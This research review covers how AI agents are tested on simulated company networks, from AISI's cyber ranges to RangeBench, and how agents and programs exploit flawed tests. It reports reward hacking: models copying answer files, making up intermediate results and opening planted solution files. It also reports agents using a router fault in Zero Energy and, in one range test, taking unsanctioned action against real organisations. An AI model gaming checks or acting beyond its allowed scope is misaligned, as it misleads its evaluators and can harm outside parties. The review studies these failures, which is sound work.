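In July 2026, AISI used these tasks to compare models that anyone can download with those that companies keep private. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

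The suite is too easy for the strongest models. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed all six of the longest tasks every time, within 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimates that these tasks take an expert 8 to 12 hours, though it had few timed human attempts to base this on.

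AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit partly because, without it, models succeed too often for AISI to estimate how long a task they can manage. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt without it, so the limit caused its lower score on that task. A tight limit penalises an agent for each fruitless search, as ARC-AGI-3 does by counting actions, so the score measures both whether the agent finds the answer and how efficiently it does so.

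AISI points out that even the expert tasks test skills in isolation. A real attack links dozens of steps across several machines, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network, to test whether an agent can carry one out.

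## Simulated company networks that take dozens of steps to cross

In a cyber range, an agent attempts a whole attack, from a first foothold to control of a company's most important systems. Unlike in most hacking challenges, it has to move through several machines, and something it finds on one, such as a password, may be useful only on another it reaches hours later.

The designers of most ranges plant a route by leaving weaknesses in several machines, so that breaking into one machine opens the way to the next. They therefore know that an agent can cross the network, and they can count how many steps of the route it completed. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, and its designers tried to make the network secure.

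### The Last Ones

AISI's The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The planted route has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in AISI's comparisons on narrow tasks. The network has no active defenders, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. A failed experiment therefore uses up little besides tokens, whereas one in NetHack can end the game.

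In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole route, finishing in 3 of 10 runs and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI later named GPT-5.5 as the second model to finish, in 2 of 10 runs. The difference between two and three successes could easily be due to chance, and The Decoder reports that the two models also did not differ significantly on AISI's expert-level tasks.

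These results depend on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have gotten further with a larger budget. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that Mythos finished 6 of 10 runs in AISI's 13 May update.

### Thirty-two small risks or one hard step

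An agent that finishes only 3 in 10 runs of 32 steps can still have a very low error rate per step. Suppose that every step has the same chance *p* of success, regardless of what happened before, and that a run ends at its first failure. The chance of finishing is then *p*³², which equals 0.3 when *p* is 0.3^(1/32), or about 96%. This means the agent fails at fewer than one step in 25.

The same model predicts how far the average run should get:

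average steps = *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³² = *p*(1 − *p*³²) / (1 − *p*) ≈ 18

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs. The three complete runs took 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 each. The mismatch is clearer in these failed runs, since the model predicts that they would stop after about 12 steps.

A bottleneck would explain both results. An agent that always completed the first 18 steps, had a 30% chance of completing the 19th, and then always completed the rest would finish 30% of its runs and average 0.3 × 32 + 0.7 × 18 = 22.2 steps, which matches. Other arrangements would match too, such as two or three fairly hard steps in the second half of the route. Variation between good and bad runs would not explain them, because a mixture of strong and weak runs with the same completion rate would average fewer than 18 steps.

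The results for Opus 4.6 suggest the same thing. It completed 16 steps on average. If it were equally likely to fail at every step, it should have finished about 22% of its runs, but it finished none of ten. This could be bad luck, since at that rate it would have about a 9% chance of finishing none. Or there may be a step that it can hardly ever complete.

Bottlenecks change what a score on a long task measures. If every step carries the same small risk, the agent needs to become more careful throughout. But an agent that fails mostly at one step may already be reliable enough, and may only be unaware of what that step requires or unable to find it. A slightly better model that gets past that step could go from 18 completed steps to 32.

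Extra tokens also help an agent stuck at a bottleneck, because it can keep trying. If the first mistake ended the run, they would make no difference. Suppose each 10 million tokens used on the hard step gives a 5% chance of getting past it. The agent then has a 30% chance with 70 million tokens and a 51% chance with 140 million. AISI found that models made further progress with larger budgets, which suggests that in many failed runs on The Last Ones, the agent ran out of tokens while still looking for a way forward.

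Cooling Tower, another AISI range, simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the result was weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial systems. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that in the May update, Mythos became the first frontier model to complete Cooling Tower.

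### How RangeBench builds its networks

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RangeBench, a benchmark of 1,148 ranges based on 287 different attack chains. The benchmark separately varies the length of the route, the number of places to search, and how much the agent knows about what it is looking for. A single range cannot show which of these causes agents to fail.

Jiang and colleagues started with 239 systems, each with one publicly known flaw, and used software agents to combine them into networks. Each network has three layers, with one vulnerable machine in each. The agent must take over the machine in one layer before it can reach the next, and each takeover counts as one hop.

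A series of vulnerable machines forms a route through a network only if each step gives the attacker the access needed for the next. For example, a flaw that only lets an attacker read files does not help if the next attack requires running commands. In a test of 200 proposed chains per method, only 4% of randomly assembled chains could be completed, compared with 60% when software checked beforehand what each step needed and provided.

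Jiang and colleagues also tested every candidate network by giving an agent instructions for each flaw and having it attack the network from start to finish. They kept the 62% in which this agent succeeded, so no agent fails on RangeBench because a network has no route through it. The selection also excludes some networks that a better agent could have completed. Kimi K3, for example, completed 12 of 150 networks that the original agent had failed.

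The benchmark separates the three possible causes of failure as follows:

- **Chain length.** A hidden objective on each vulnerable machine shows whether a run got through one, two or three hops. All three measurements come from the same run, so the first machine is equally hard in each.
- **Search space.** Each chain appears in four networks, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. The route stays the same, and only the machines around it change.
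- **Prior information.** At the lowest level, the agent gets the address of the entry point and its objective. The middle level adds a map of the network. The highest adds the services to target, their known flaws and any passwords needed, but no instructions for the attacks.

Each agent had one run per range and condition, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour.

### Results for chain length, network size and information

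The first results are for agents with the most information. The last column is the average success rate per hop after the first hop, calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Success per later hop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 73% |

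Jiang and colleagues emphasise that between 24.5% and 47% of the runs that took the first machine failed later, which they describe as a gap between getting into a network and sustaining an attack. But some runs will fail later whenever success at each hop is uncertain, and every model had a higher success rate per hop after the first machine than on it. Kimi K3, which also has a published two-hop figure (64.2%), had an 87% success rate on each of the second and third hops.

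The later machines may look easier only because the runs that reached them were on ranges whose first machine suited the agent. Those runs also had less of their hour left. Even so, these figures provide little evidence that agents lose track of what they are doing as an attack goes on, since the compounding chance of failure at each machine can explain most of the decline.

Enlarging the network from about 7 machines to about 50 lowered every model's success rate by roughly 10 percentage points. Kimi K3's rate fell from 60.8% to 50.2%, while its median number of tool calls rose about 70%, from 104 to 177.

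All of these runs used the highest level of information, so the agents already knew which services to look for. Without that information, 43 extra machines might hurt an agent's performance far more, but Jiang and colleagues did not publish a comparison of sizes at the lower levels. Some of the fall in success probably came from running out of time. In the largest networks, the median run took 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and 64 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so about half of their runs or more seem to have used up the one-hour limit.

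Information had the largest effect.

| Model | Address and objective | With a network map | With services, flaws and passwords |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

Giving the models a map raised their scores by 2 to 5 points, while naming the flaws and supplying the passwords raised them by 17 to 36. With all the information, Kimi K3 gained nearly half of the points it had been missing, about the same share as the strongest models gained from the hint booklets in TextQuests. Luna gained only a fifth, and the weaker models in TextQuests also gained little from the hints.

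In further runs with Kimi K3, having less information hurt the agent more after it got inside the network than at the entry point. Given only an address and an objective, it took the first machine in 46% of runs, and in a third of those it went on to take all three. Given full information, it took the first machine in 74% of runs, and in three quarters of those it took all three. Without full information, the agent still had the address of the entry point, but it had to find its next target in each new layer.

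This is stronger evidence about exploration than the results for chain length, but it doesn't isolate exploration. The highest level of information saves the agent some searching, but Jiang and colleagues point out that the flaws are public, so their names may also help the model recall attacks in its training data. The passwords may let the agent skip some work altogether.

The scores may also understate what the models can do. Luna's median run used only 86 tool calls and 27 minutes, well within both limits, so it often stopped early. Jiang and colleagues also counted refusals to carry out an attack as failures. None of the four models was among the strongest of December 2026.

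A limit of one hour would also make some longer attacks impossible. On Zero Energy, the fastest successful run took more than five hours.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped AISI, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security architecture.

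The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* explains that the company's Windows systems are split into three groups for corporate work, management and research. Its defenses include encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on individual machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The agent starts on a machine with network access but no login. Its goal is to gain control of the research group, which it proves by recovering a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the agent no guidance beyond this goal.

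| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median tokens | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | 73.1 million | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | – | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Mathur also calls the network weakly defended, but that is AISI's description of The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

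Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. An agent would need about a 99% chance of completing each step to reach even that rate on an attack with 32 equally risky steps. The number of steps Zero Energy requires is unknown because it has no planted route whose steps could be counted.

The designers did not plant a route through the network, so until the two Astra models succeeded, they could not know whether GPT-5.6 Sol had missed a route or none existed. The success counts leave out partial progress, so they don't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding.

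The contrast between no successes and a perfect record probably exaggerates the difference between the models, since a single hard step can produce it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a smaller gap on CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack scenarios, where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 59%. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the challenges rated hard and GPT-6 Astra 39%, and neither solved any in the highest category.

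### Forming and testing hypotheses

According to AISI, the agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services and designed experiments to test them. They also combined what they had learned on different systems and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that none of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this kind of behaviour.

A failed experiment on a protected system adds nothing to the score, and many failed before the agent found a way through. GPT-6 Astra kept experimenting for a median of almost 43 hours. The agents could score only at the end, but a new login or access to another machine gave them a clear sign of progress along the way.

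The agents still relied heavily on prior knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, much of which a model can learn from published material. They had to work out how this general knowledge applied to a particular network, much as GPT-6 Astra had to with its NetHack dungeon. Unlike in RangeBench, they had no planted flaw to recognise.

AISI's description does not show how much each ability contributed. Researchers could estimate this by rerunning the same models with a list of the weaknesses they eventually used, as RangeBench does at its highest level of information. If a run then took two hours instead of fifteen, it would mean the models spent most of the original time finding those weaknesses.

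### Limits of the Zero Energy result

Several features of the test made the agents' task easier than a real attack. AISI disabled the misuse safeguards that might make the public versions of the models refuse the task. No security team watched the network or responded to alarms, so the agents could experiment for days without anyone shutting them out. A Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets was off because it worked badly on the simulated machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

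The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI, quoted by Help Net Security, calls unusual today. It had no cloud-based login service, no real users and none of the old equipment that accumulates in most companies. These differences could make it easier to break into than a real network, or harder, since old equipment and careless users often give attackers a way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

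The objective was also narrow, because an agent that obtains an administrator's password has not yet found or removed any research data. However, AISI considers the results a minimum, because a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve them.

### A fault in the test itself

The most serious limitation was a configuration error in the range's router. AISI had intended the agent to take over machines on the outer edge of the network first and use them to get inside. The error let the agent skip that stage and reach protected internal systems directly from its starting machine, though it still had no login. Mathur quotes AISI calling this "assumed compromise", the term for a test that starts with the attacker already inside.

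The error affected every run, so none of the 23 successes shows that a model can break into Zero Energy from outside. If an agent could get through the missing stage only half the time, twelve successes in twelve runs would become about six. But the extra access was not enough by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol also had it and failed every time.

The network had also been checked more thoroughly than most tests are. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as threat-modelled, meaning that the designers had considered how an attacker might approach it, and says it had passed a security design review. Such a review examines the plan, so it can miss a router that was set up differently, while an agent that spends 15 hours probing the network tests what the designers actually built.

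It is hard to say whether using this fault counts as attacking the fictional company or exploiting the test. In The Last Ones, an agent that skipped a planted stage would clearly have departed from the intended route. Zero Energy has no intended sequence of attacks, and AISI gave the agents only an objective. Because real companies also misconfigure routers, the agents had no obvious way to tell that the faulty router was a mistake in the simulation and not one of the company's own weaknesses.

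The fault still resembles the early part of a delayed-payoff exploit. Getting past the router earned nothing, and the reward came only when the agent recovered the administrator's password many hours later. Unlike in Camera Dropbox, the agents were not knowingly giving up an intended solution for a detour with a higher reward. They also had an immediate sign that getting past the router was useful, since it gave them access to new systems.

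A grader that checks only the final password would accept a run whether or not the agent used a fault in the network's isolation. Someone has to examine the trajectory, or test the isolation separately, to tell the difference. This is harder in a range without a planted route, because its designers hope to see unexpected paths.

An agent that gets past the intended boundary can also affect more than its score. In one range test, AISI found agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later ran Zero Energy with no internet connection.

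AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test two starting positions, one outside and one inside. Comparing the two would show how much of the attack the faulty router let the agents skip.

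## Loopholes that agents and programs found in NetHack itself

In AISI's Zero Energy range, it was hard to tell whether the agents had exploited the test or just attacked the simulated company. Two NetHack cases are clearer, though neither player was a language model agent. In 2023, a neural network collected the reward for reaching a character called the Oracle without going near the Oracle's level. In 2019, a program won the game in just over seven minutes because its makers could predict every random number. Both exploits required long preparation with no immediate payoff.

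### A reward made from a language model's preferences

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used the preferences of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to build a reward that would guide a neural network through NetHack long before it reached a distant goal.

NetHack shows a text message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues gave Llama 2 pairs of these messages, half a million in all, and asked which message in each pair, if either, was the better sign of progress. They then trained a second network to give each message a rating *r*, so that the formula

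chance of preferring A to B = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

matched Llama 2's choices as closely as possible. If message A is rated 1 point above message B, the formula predicts that Llama 2 prefers A about 73% of the time.

Finally, they trained a policy with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Matthews and colleagues also used. Each time a message from the better-rated half appeared, the policy received a reward equal to the message's rating divided by the cube of the number of times that message had appeared in the game. The reward for a second appearance was therefore an eighth of the reward for the first, which encouraged variety.

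Klissarov and colleagues used Llama 2 only before this training began. It never chose an action or suggested a strategy, and the policy learned to play by trial and error over many games. They also tried letting a language model choose the actions, but it made no progress.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

The Oracle lives on one of dungeon levels 5 to 9. In a standard test task, the player earns 50 points for standing next to the Oracle and nothing before that. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without learning from human games.

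Klissarov and colleagues added the two rewards together, multiplying the task reward by 10 and the message reward by 0.1. Reaching the Oracle was then worth 500, while a new message rated one standard deviation above average was worth 0.1. The trained policy succeeded in about 30% of games. (Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case, give 40%.)

The success check looks only at the screen. As D'Oro's *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* explains, the task counts as solved when the Oracle's symbol appears in a cell near the player's own symbol. The policy learned to produce that picture on the first level:

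1. The character survives, often for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse. While the character hallucinates, the game displays monsters as other, randomly chosen ones.
3. It finds another monster and stands next to it without attacking.
4. It waits until that monster looks like the Oracle, and the 50 points arrive.

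A reader of D'Oro's post objected that the last step should rarely work. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle would require around 137 turns next to a creature that may be attacking. One of the two lead authors then found that pressing Enter changes the hallucinated image without advancing game time, so the monster can't attack. If each press picks one of 385 types at random, a thousand presses would produce the Oracle 93% of the time. Most of the failures therefore probably came earlier, when the character died or never met a mold.

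Klissarov and colleagues discovered the exploit when they watched the successful policies play, out of curiosity, and saw that the character almost never left the first level. The success rate alone had looked like a breakthrough. They then changed the check so that success counted only when the character was not hallucinating. Policies trained on the new version still reached the Oracle, so the method could learn the intended route, but they succeeded less often than policies that used the exploit.

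Under the task's own reward, the exploit earns nothing for thousands of turns and then everything at once. The delay is shorter under the combined reward used in training. Llama 2's preferences gave high ratings to messages about killing monsters and to the game's question about whether to eat a corpse, so the policy probably earned a little for killing the mold and stepping onto its corpse. That would have made the first half of the exploit easier to learn.

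### Did deeper exploration expose the loophole?

Earlier methods had not found this exploit. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected that the reward based on Llama 2 had made the search powerful enough to reach rarer parts of the game.

The experiments partly test this. A policy trained on the task reward alone did not find the exploit. Policies given one of three established novelty bonuses made no meaningful progress on the task, and neither did a policy rewarded equally for every message. So rewarding novelty was not enough, and Llama 2's preferences evidently contributed something.

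It is less clear what they contributed. Policies trained with them survived longer and killed more monsters, so they had more chances to meet a yellow mold. These policies also earned small rewards along the way. Either the extra chances or the small rewards could explain the result, but only the extra chances fit the suggestion about deeper exploration.

When Klissarov and colleagues rephrased their instructions to Llama 2 without much changing the meaning, the resulting policy went down the dungeon and found the real Oracle. This policy and the one from the original wording both had a reward that encouraged exploration, but only the original policy learned the exploit. Exploration may have helped it find the exploit, but did not determine which route each policy settled on.

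Researchers could separate the explanations with a few further comparisons:

- **Count the opportunities.** Record how often each policy, during training, stands next to a monster while hallucinating. If policies without the message reward almost never do, they lacked the opportunity. If they often do and still don't learn the exploit, exploration is not the main explanation.
- **Remove the small rewards.** Leave out messages about killing and eating but keep those about doors and hidden passages. If the policy still explores widely but no longer finds the exploit, the small rewards were leading it there.
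- **Start near the end.** Train a policy on the task reward alone, but start its games next to a monster with the character already hallucinating. If it quickly learns to press Enter, its difficulty in the full game was getting that far.

Each comparison would need many training runs, since a slight rewording was enough to change the outcome.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because each reward alone led to acceptable behaviour and the exploit appeared only when they added the two. But the task reward already contained the loophole. The policy trained on that reward alone was too weak to exploit it, and adding the message reward made the agent capable enough to do so.

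Greater ability can also lead a policy to avoid an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft experiment in which a glitch made an item appear in the player's inventory without being crafted. The reward counted the item, but the player couldn't use it to make anything else. A policy that started from a general model of human play learned the glitch and got stuck. One that started from a model of players' first few minutes, when people craft basic tools properly, did not. The researchers attribute this to the second policy having learned enough about crafting to reach larger rewards. Those rewards came later than the exploit's, so an agent with more foresight would avoid the exploit. In the Oracle task, more foresight would instead make an agent more likely to use the exploit there.

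### Predicting every random number

NetHack gets its random numbers from a formula, so the seed fixes the whole sequence. TAEB's *Predicting and controlling NetHack's randomness* (2009) lists some of the outcomes these numbers determine, including how hard a monster hits, what a purple-red potion does and whether a fountain grants a wish. Anyone who knows the seed and keeps count of the numbers used can predict all of this.

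A player called Adeon did so on a public server in 2009 and could obtain unlimited wishes. According to NetHackWiki's *Random number generator*, the server then switched from clock-based seeds to unpredictable ones from the operating system, and began changing the seed during play.

Ten years later, a program called SWAGGINZZZ won on the same server. Its makers, who call themselves Aransentin, Breggan, Hampe and Pellsson, explain the method in *SWAGGINZZZ*. They could not predict the seed, but there are only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible seeds. They chose a Tourist because the character's random starting amounts of gold, darts and food are enough to identify the seed.

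Checking every seed after a game had started would have taken weeks, so the makers computed the starting inventory for every seed in advance. They used every computer they could find and some rented 72-core machines, and sorted the results into a table of about 100 gigabytes. Once a game began, finding its seed took at most 32 comparisons. The server evidently did not change the seed during this game. NetHackWiki describes changing the seed mid-game as a protection in an older version of NetHack, so it may not have carried over to the newer one.

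Once the makers knew the seed, they could run an identical copy of the game on their own machine. While the character on the server stood still, one of them spent six minutes playing the copy to find a fountain next to a wall. The program did the rest in about a minute. Walking into a wall uses up a random number but no game time, so the program could skip unfavourable numbers until the next one would produce a wish.

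It played the whole game this way, one stage at a time. If an attempt failed in the copy, the program skipped one number and tried again from the same point. If a stage succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the character in the copy dies or fails about a thousand times, while the character on the server only bumps into a wall. Antithesis's search also retries from saved states, but SWAGGINZZZ's makers could identify the seed of a live game, so the inputs they found worked there too.

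SWAGGINZZZ used 90 wishes and won after 2,087 turns, compared with 37,140 for GPT-6 Astra. Its makers had to prepare the table and write about 3,000 lines of code before the game gave any reward. The record leaves out a number of games that they abandoned when bugs in the program made the copy and the server fall out of sync.

Ryan and colleagues report that the tricks for using up random numbers without taking any turns were "quickly patched out". People had the idea and wrote the program, so this is not evidence that an AI agent would find such an exploit by itself.

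Both exploits relied on an action that takes no game time. Pressing Enter changed the hallucinated monster and walking into a wall changed the next random number, so the player could keep trying until they got the result they wanted. A test designer could look for such actions automatically by listing every command that changes something without advancing the turn counter.

### Rules, success check and software

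Dharna and colleagues distinguish exploits of a flawed reward from exploits of a flawed environment, and note that the boundary is blurred. For NetHack, a more useful distinction is whether an exploit targets the game's rules, the check that decides success, or the underlying software, because BALROG's progress score would treat these differently.

| Target | Example | BALROG's progress score | Signs in the trajectory |
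| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game rules | Staying near the entrance and killing monsters for points | Rises a little, through experience levels | A long stay on the first few levels |
| Success check | Hallucinating the Oracle | Gives no credit for the Oracle | Hallucination, repeated presses of Enter, success on level 1 |
| Software | Predicting the random numbers | 100% | Repeated walks into a wall, then 90 wishes |

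Rule exploits use the game as designed, but for something other than winning. Many high-scoring entries in the 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the early levels to kill monsters, according to Dharna and colleagues. In Klissarov and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained on NetHack's own score killed its pet in 99.4% of games. Killing the pet earns points immediately and stops it from killing monsters that would have earned the policy points later. A policy trained only on Llama 2's preferences killed its pet in 33% of games and still got a higher score. Some of this fighting would count as skill on BALROG. A reader of the trajectory would easily see what the policy was doing, but might mistake it for cautious play.

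BALROG's score would not reward the hallucinated Oracle, because it counts only dungeon depth and experience levels. It could also help detect the exploit, since nobody can meet the real Oracle without going down to dungeon level 5. A grader could automatically flag any success in a game that never got that far. The thousands of turns before the character eats the mold look like ordinary play, and people do kill monsters and eat them. The exploit becomes obvious only near the end, when the character stands next to a monster and the policy repeatedly presses Enter.

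SWAGGINZZZ did win the game, so no measure of results would expose the exploit. An experienced player might become suspicious after watching a recording, because the character is impossibly lucky and keeps walking into a wall. But the recording does not show the table, which is most of the exploit.

A language model agent's trajectory would show more, because it includes the programs the agent runs as well as its moves. A reader could find the code if the agent built such a table during the run, but would see only a brief search through a file if the agent had saved the table in an earlier run. BALROG's harness accepts only game commands, so an agent can't build or use a table there. An agent could do so wherever the random numbers are still predictable and the harness lets it write programs and keep files, as GPT-6 Astra's did.

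## Test tasks with a shortcut planted several steps away

Klissarov and colleagues discovered the Oracle exploit because they happened to watch the successful games. They did not know in advance that it existed or how many steps it took, so they could not measure how many policies had come close to finding it. A designer who plants an exploit in a task knows where it is and how many steps lead to it, and can have a program record every use.

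A task with a planted shortcut has one route to the honest solution and another to the exploit. Lengthening the honest route makes the exploit more tempting, while lengthening the route to the exploit makes it harder to find and less worthwhile. To test whether an agent would work towards an exploit with a delayed reward, researchers have to lengthen only the route to the exploit.

Agents often take an exploit when it is easy to find. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on predicting values from tables of data. In one task, the training and test data came from the same sources, such as the same users or devices, so an agent could look up a source's earlier values instead of finding a general rule. Across three tasks, agents exploited such flaws in 60% of runs, and in 54% when their instructions warned against it. These rates are a useful baseline because the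 agents hardly had to search for the exploit.

### Chains of up to seven stages

ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie, two earlier tests for exploits in programming, use single-step tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead links tasks into chains of two to seven stages. In one chain, the agent finds an unusual period in a server log, extracts the identifiers of certain requests from that period, and matches them to records stored elsewhere. Every chain has an honest solution, and a grader outside the agent's workspace recomputes the results.

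Thaman reports adding no deliberate exploits to the standard set-up, which follows common practice in leaving grading scripts and related files where the agent can read them. However, the harness adds decoy files and logs every file the agent reads or changes. Fixed rules then sort suspicious actions into six types of exploit.

Among 13 models, all from late 2025 or earlier, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and early training but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards.

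Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two stages, rose moderately up to four, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five, and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth stage being the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. The agent can test its work on the earlier stages, but it has to submit the fifth without knowing whether it is right.

The evidence for this jump is weak. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so an average of 8.1% over 13 models is about five chains out of 65. Longer chains also give an agent more opportunities to cheat, so the rate would rise even if the agent were no more likely to cheat at any one stage. With a constant 1.7% chance of using an exploit at each stage, it would use one in 3.3% of two-stage chains, 8.1% of five-stage chains and 11.2% of seven-stage chains.

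Lengthening the chain is also a poor way to study delayed payoffs, because it lengthens the honest route while the exploits remain short. Extracting the request identifiers honestly takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the files, found one containing the answers and copied them in two calls. The most common exploit in the chains was to skip laborious early work by making up its results. This exploit saves more work in a longer chain, so even a greedy agent would choose it.

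A separate experiment varied the honest route more cleanly. Thaman made the tasks harder with larger data sets, tighter limits and extra checks, but left the available exploits unchanged. The median honest success went from 12 tool calls to 23. Every model's exploit rate rose:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
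| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

*SpecBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in programming, where the gap between visible and real performance grows with task size. Thaman did not run the opposite comparison, in which the exploit is moved further away and the honest task stays the same.

Thaman also hardened the environment by hiding files the agent did not need, randomizing intermediate results, checking each stage, and protecting the grader more strictly. Together these measures cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). Of the four, stricter grader protection had the largest effect on its own, lowering the exploit rate to 3.8%.

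This is useful advice for benchmark builders, but it provides little evidence about distance. Much of the hardening removes exploits altogether, though Thaman describes it as making them more complex. If the file of answers has been removed, an agent cannot copy it, so the result does not show whether the agent would have followed a longer route to the same file.

### Answers hidden deeper in a file system

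Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied the distance to the exploit separately from other factors. They used text games from the TextArena collection and gave the agent a simulated file system alongside each one. In single-player games, they planted a file containing the solution, or a bug in the game's code that the agent could read about and use. In two-player games, they planted one file that revealed the opponent's instructions and another that let the agent insert text into what the opponent saw.

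A program flags each exploit, for example when the agent opens the solution file, so no person or language model has to judge the trajectory. Twelve models played three consecutive games per run, and the table shows the average share of runs in which they used each exploit.

| Planted exploit | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% |
| Opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| Solution file | 12.7% |
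| Inserting text into the opponent's view | 3.8% |

Roth and colleagues first made the tasks harder to solve honestly. They reduced the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two and increased the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle from three to seven. As in Thaman's experiment, exploit rates rose for most models.

Roth and colleagues then kept Wordle the same and moved the solution file. At level 0, the prompt gives the file's location. At level 1, the file is in the agent's starting folder, but the agent has to list the folder to see it. Levels 2 and 3 put it one and two folders deeper, and level 4 adds more decoys. At level 5, the file is also encrypted, with the key in a different folder. Five models played 30 runs at each level, and exploit rates fell steadily as the file became harder to reach.

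Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file in every run at level 0 and in none at any higher level, even though a single command would have revealed it at level 1. They evidently left it unopened at the higher levels because they didn't look for it, so a test that began at level 1 would have made them seem honest.

Roth and colleagues acknowledge that opening a file is not always cheating. An agent may do it out of curiosity, especially at level 0, where the prompt has just mentioned the file. But the researchers also cite written reasoning in which models recognised that they were breaking the rules, and agents that used the same exploit repeatedly.

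In runs of ten consecutive Wordle games, three models often played several games before their first exploit and then exploited in nearly every later game. Roth and colleagues call exploiting "addictive", but memory could explain the pattern just as well, because the agent kept its full history and knew where the file was after the first exploit. The later games therefore show how often the agent reused a known exploit, and only the first few also depended on whether it looked for one. A test that stopped after one game would have missed many of these cases.

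The file experiment is the closest of these to the comparison needed to study delayed payoffs, but its distances are small. Even level 5 takes only a modest number of file commands, and these don't count as game turns, so searching uses only tokens. Level 5 also requires decryption, which adds a skill as well as distance. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of large software projects, recorded agents attempting much longer exploits that nobody had planted, some taking 30 to 40 steps or more.

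### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues approached the problem through training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a run also strengthens the earlier actions that led to it. This is how an agent learns to open a door so it can reach a treasure later, or to block a camera so it can gain an extra point later.

Their method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), breaks this link. It trains each action only on

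immediate reward + approval

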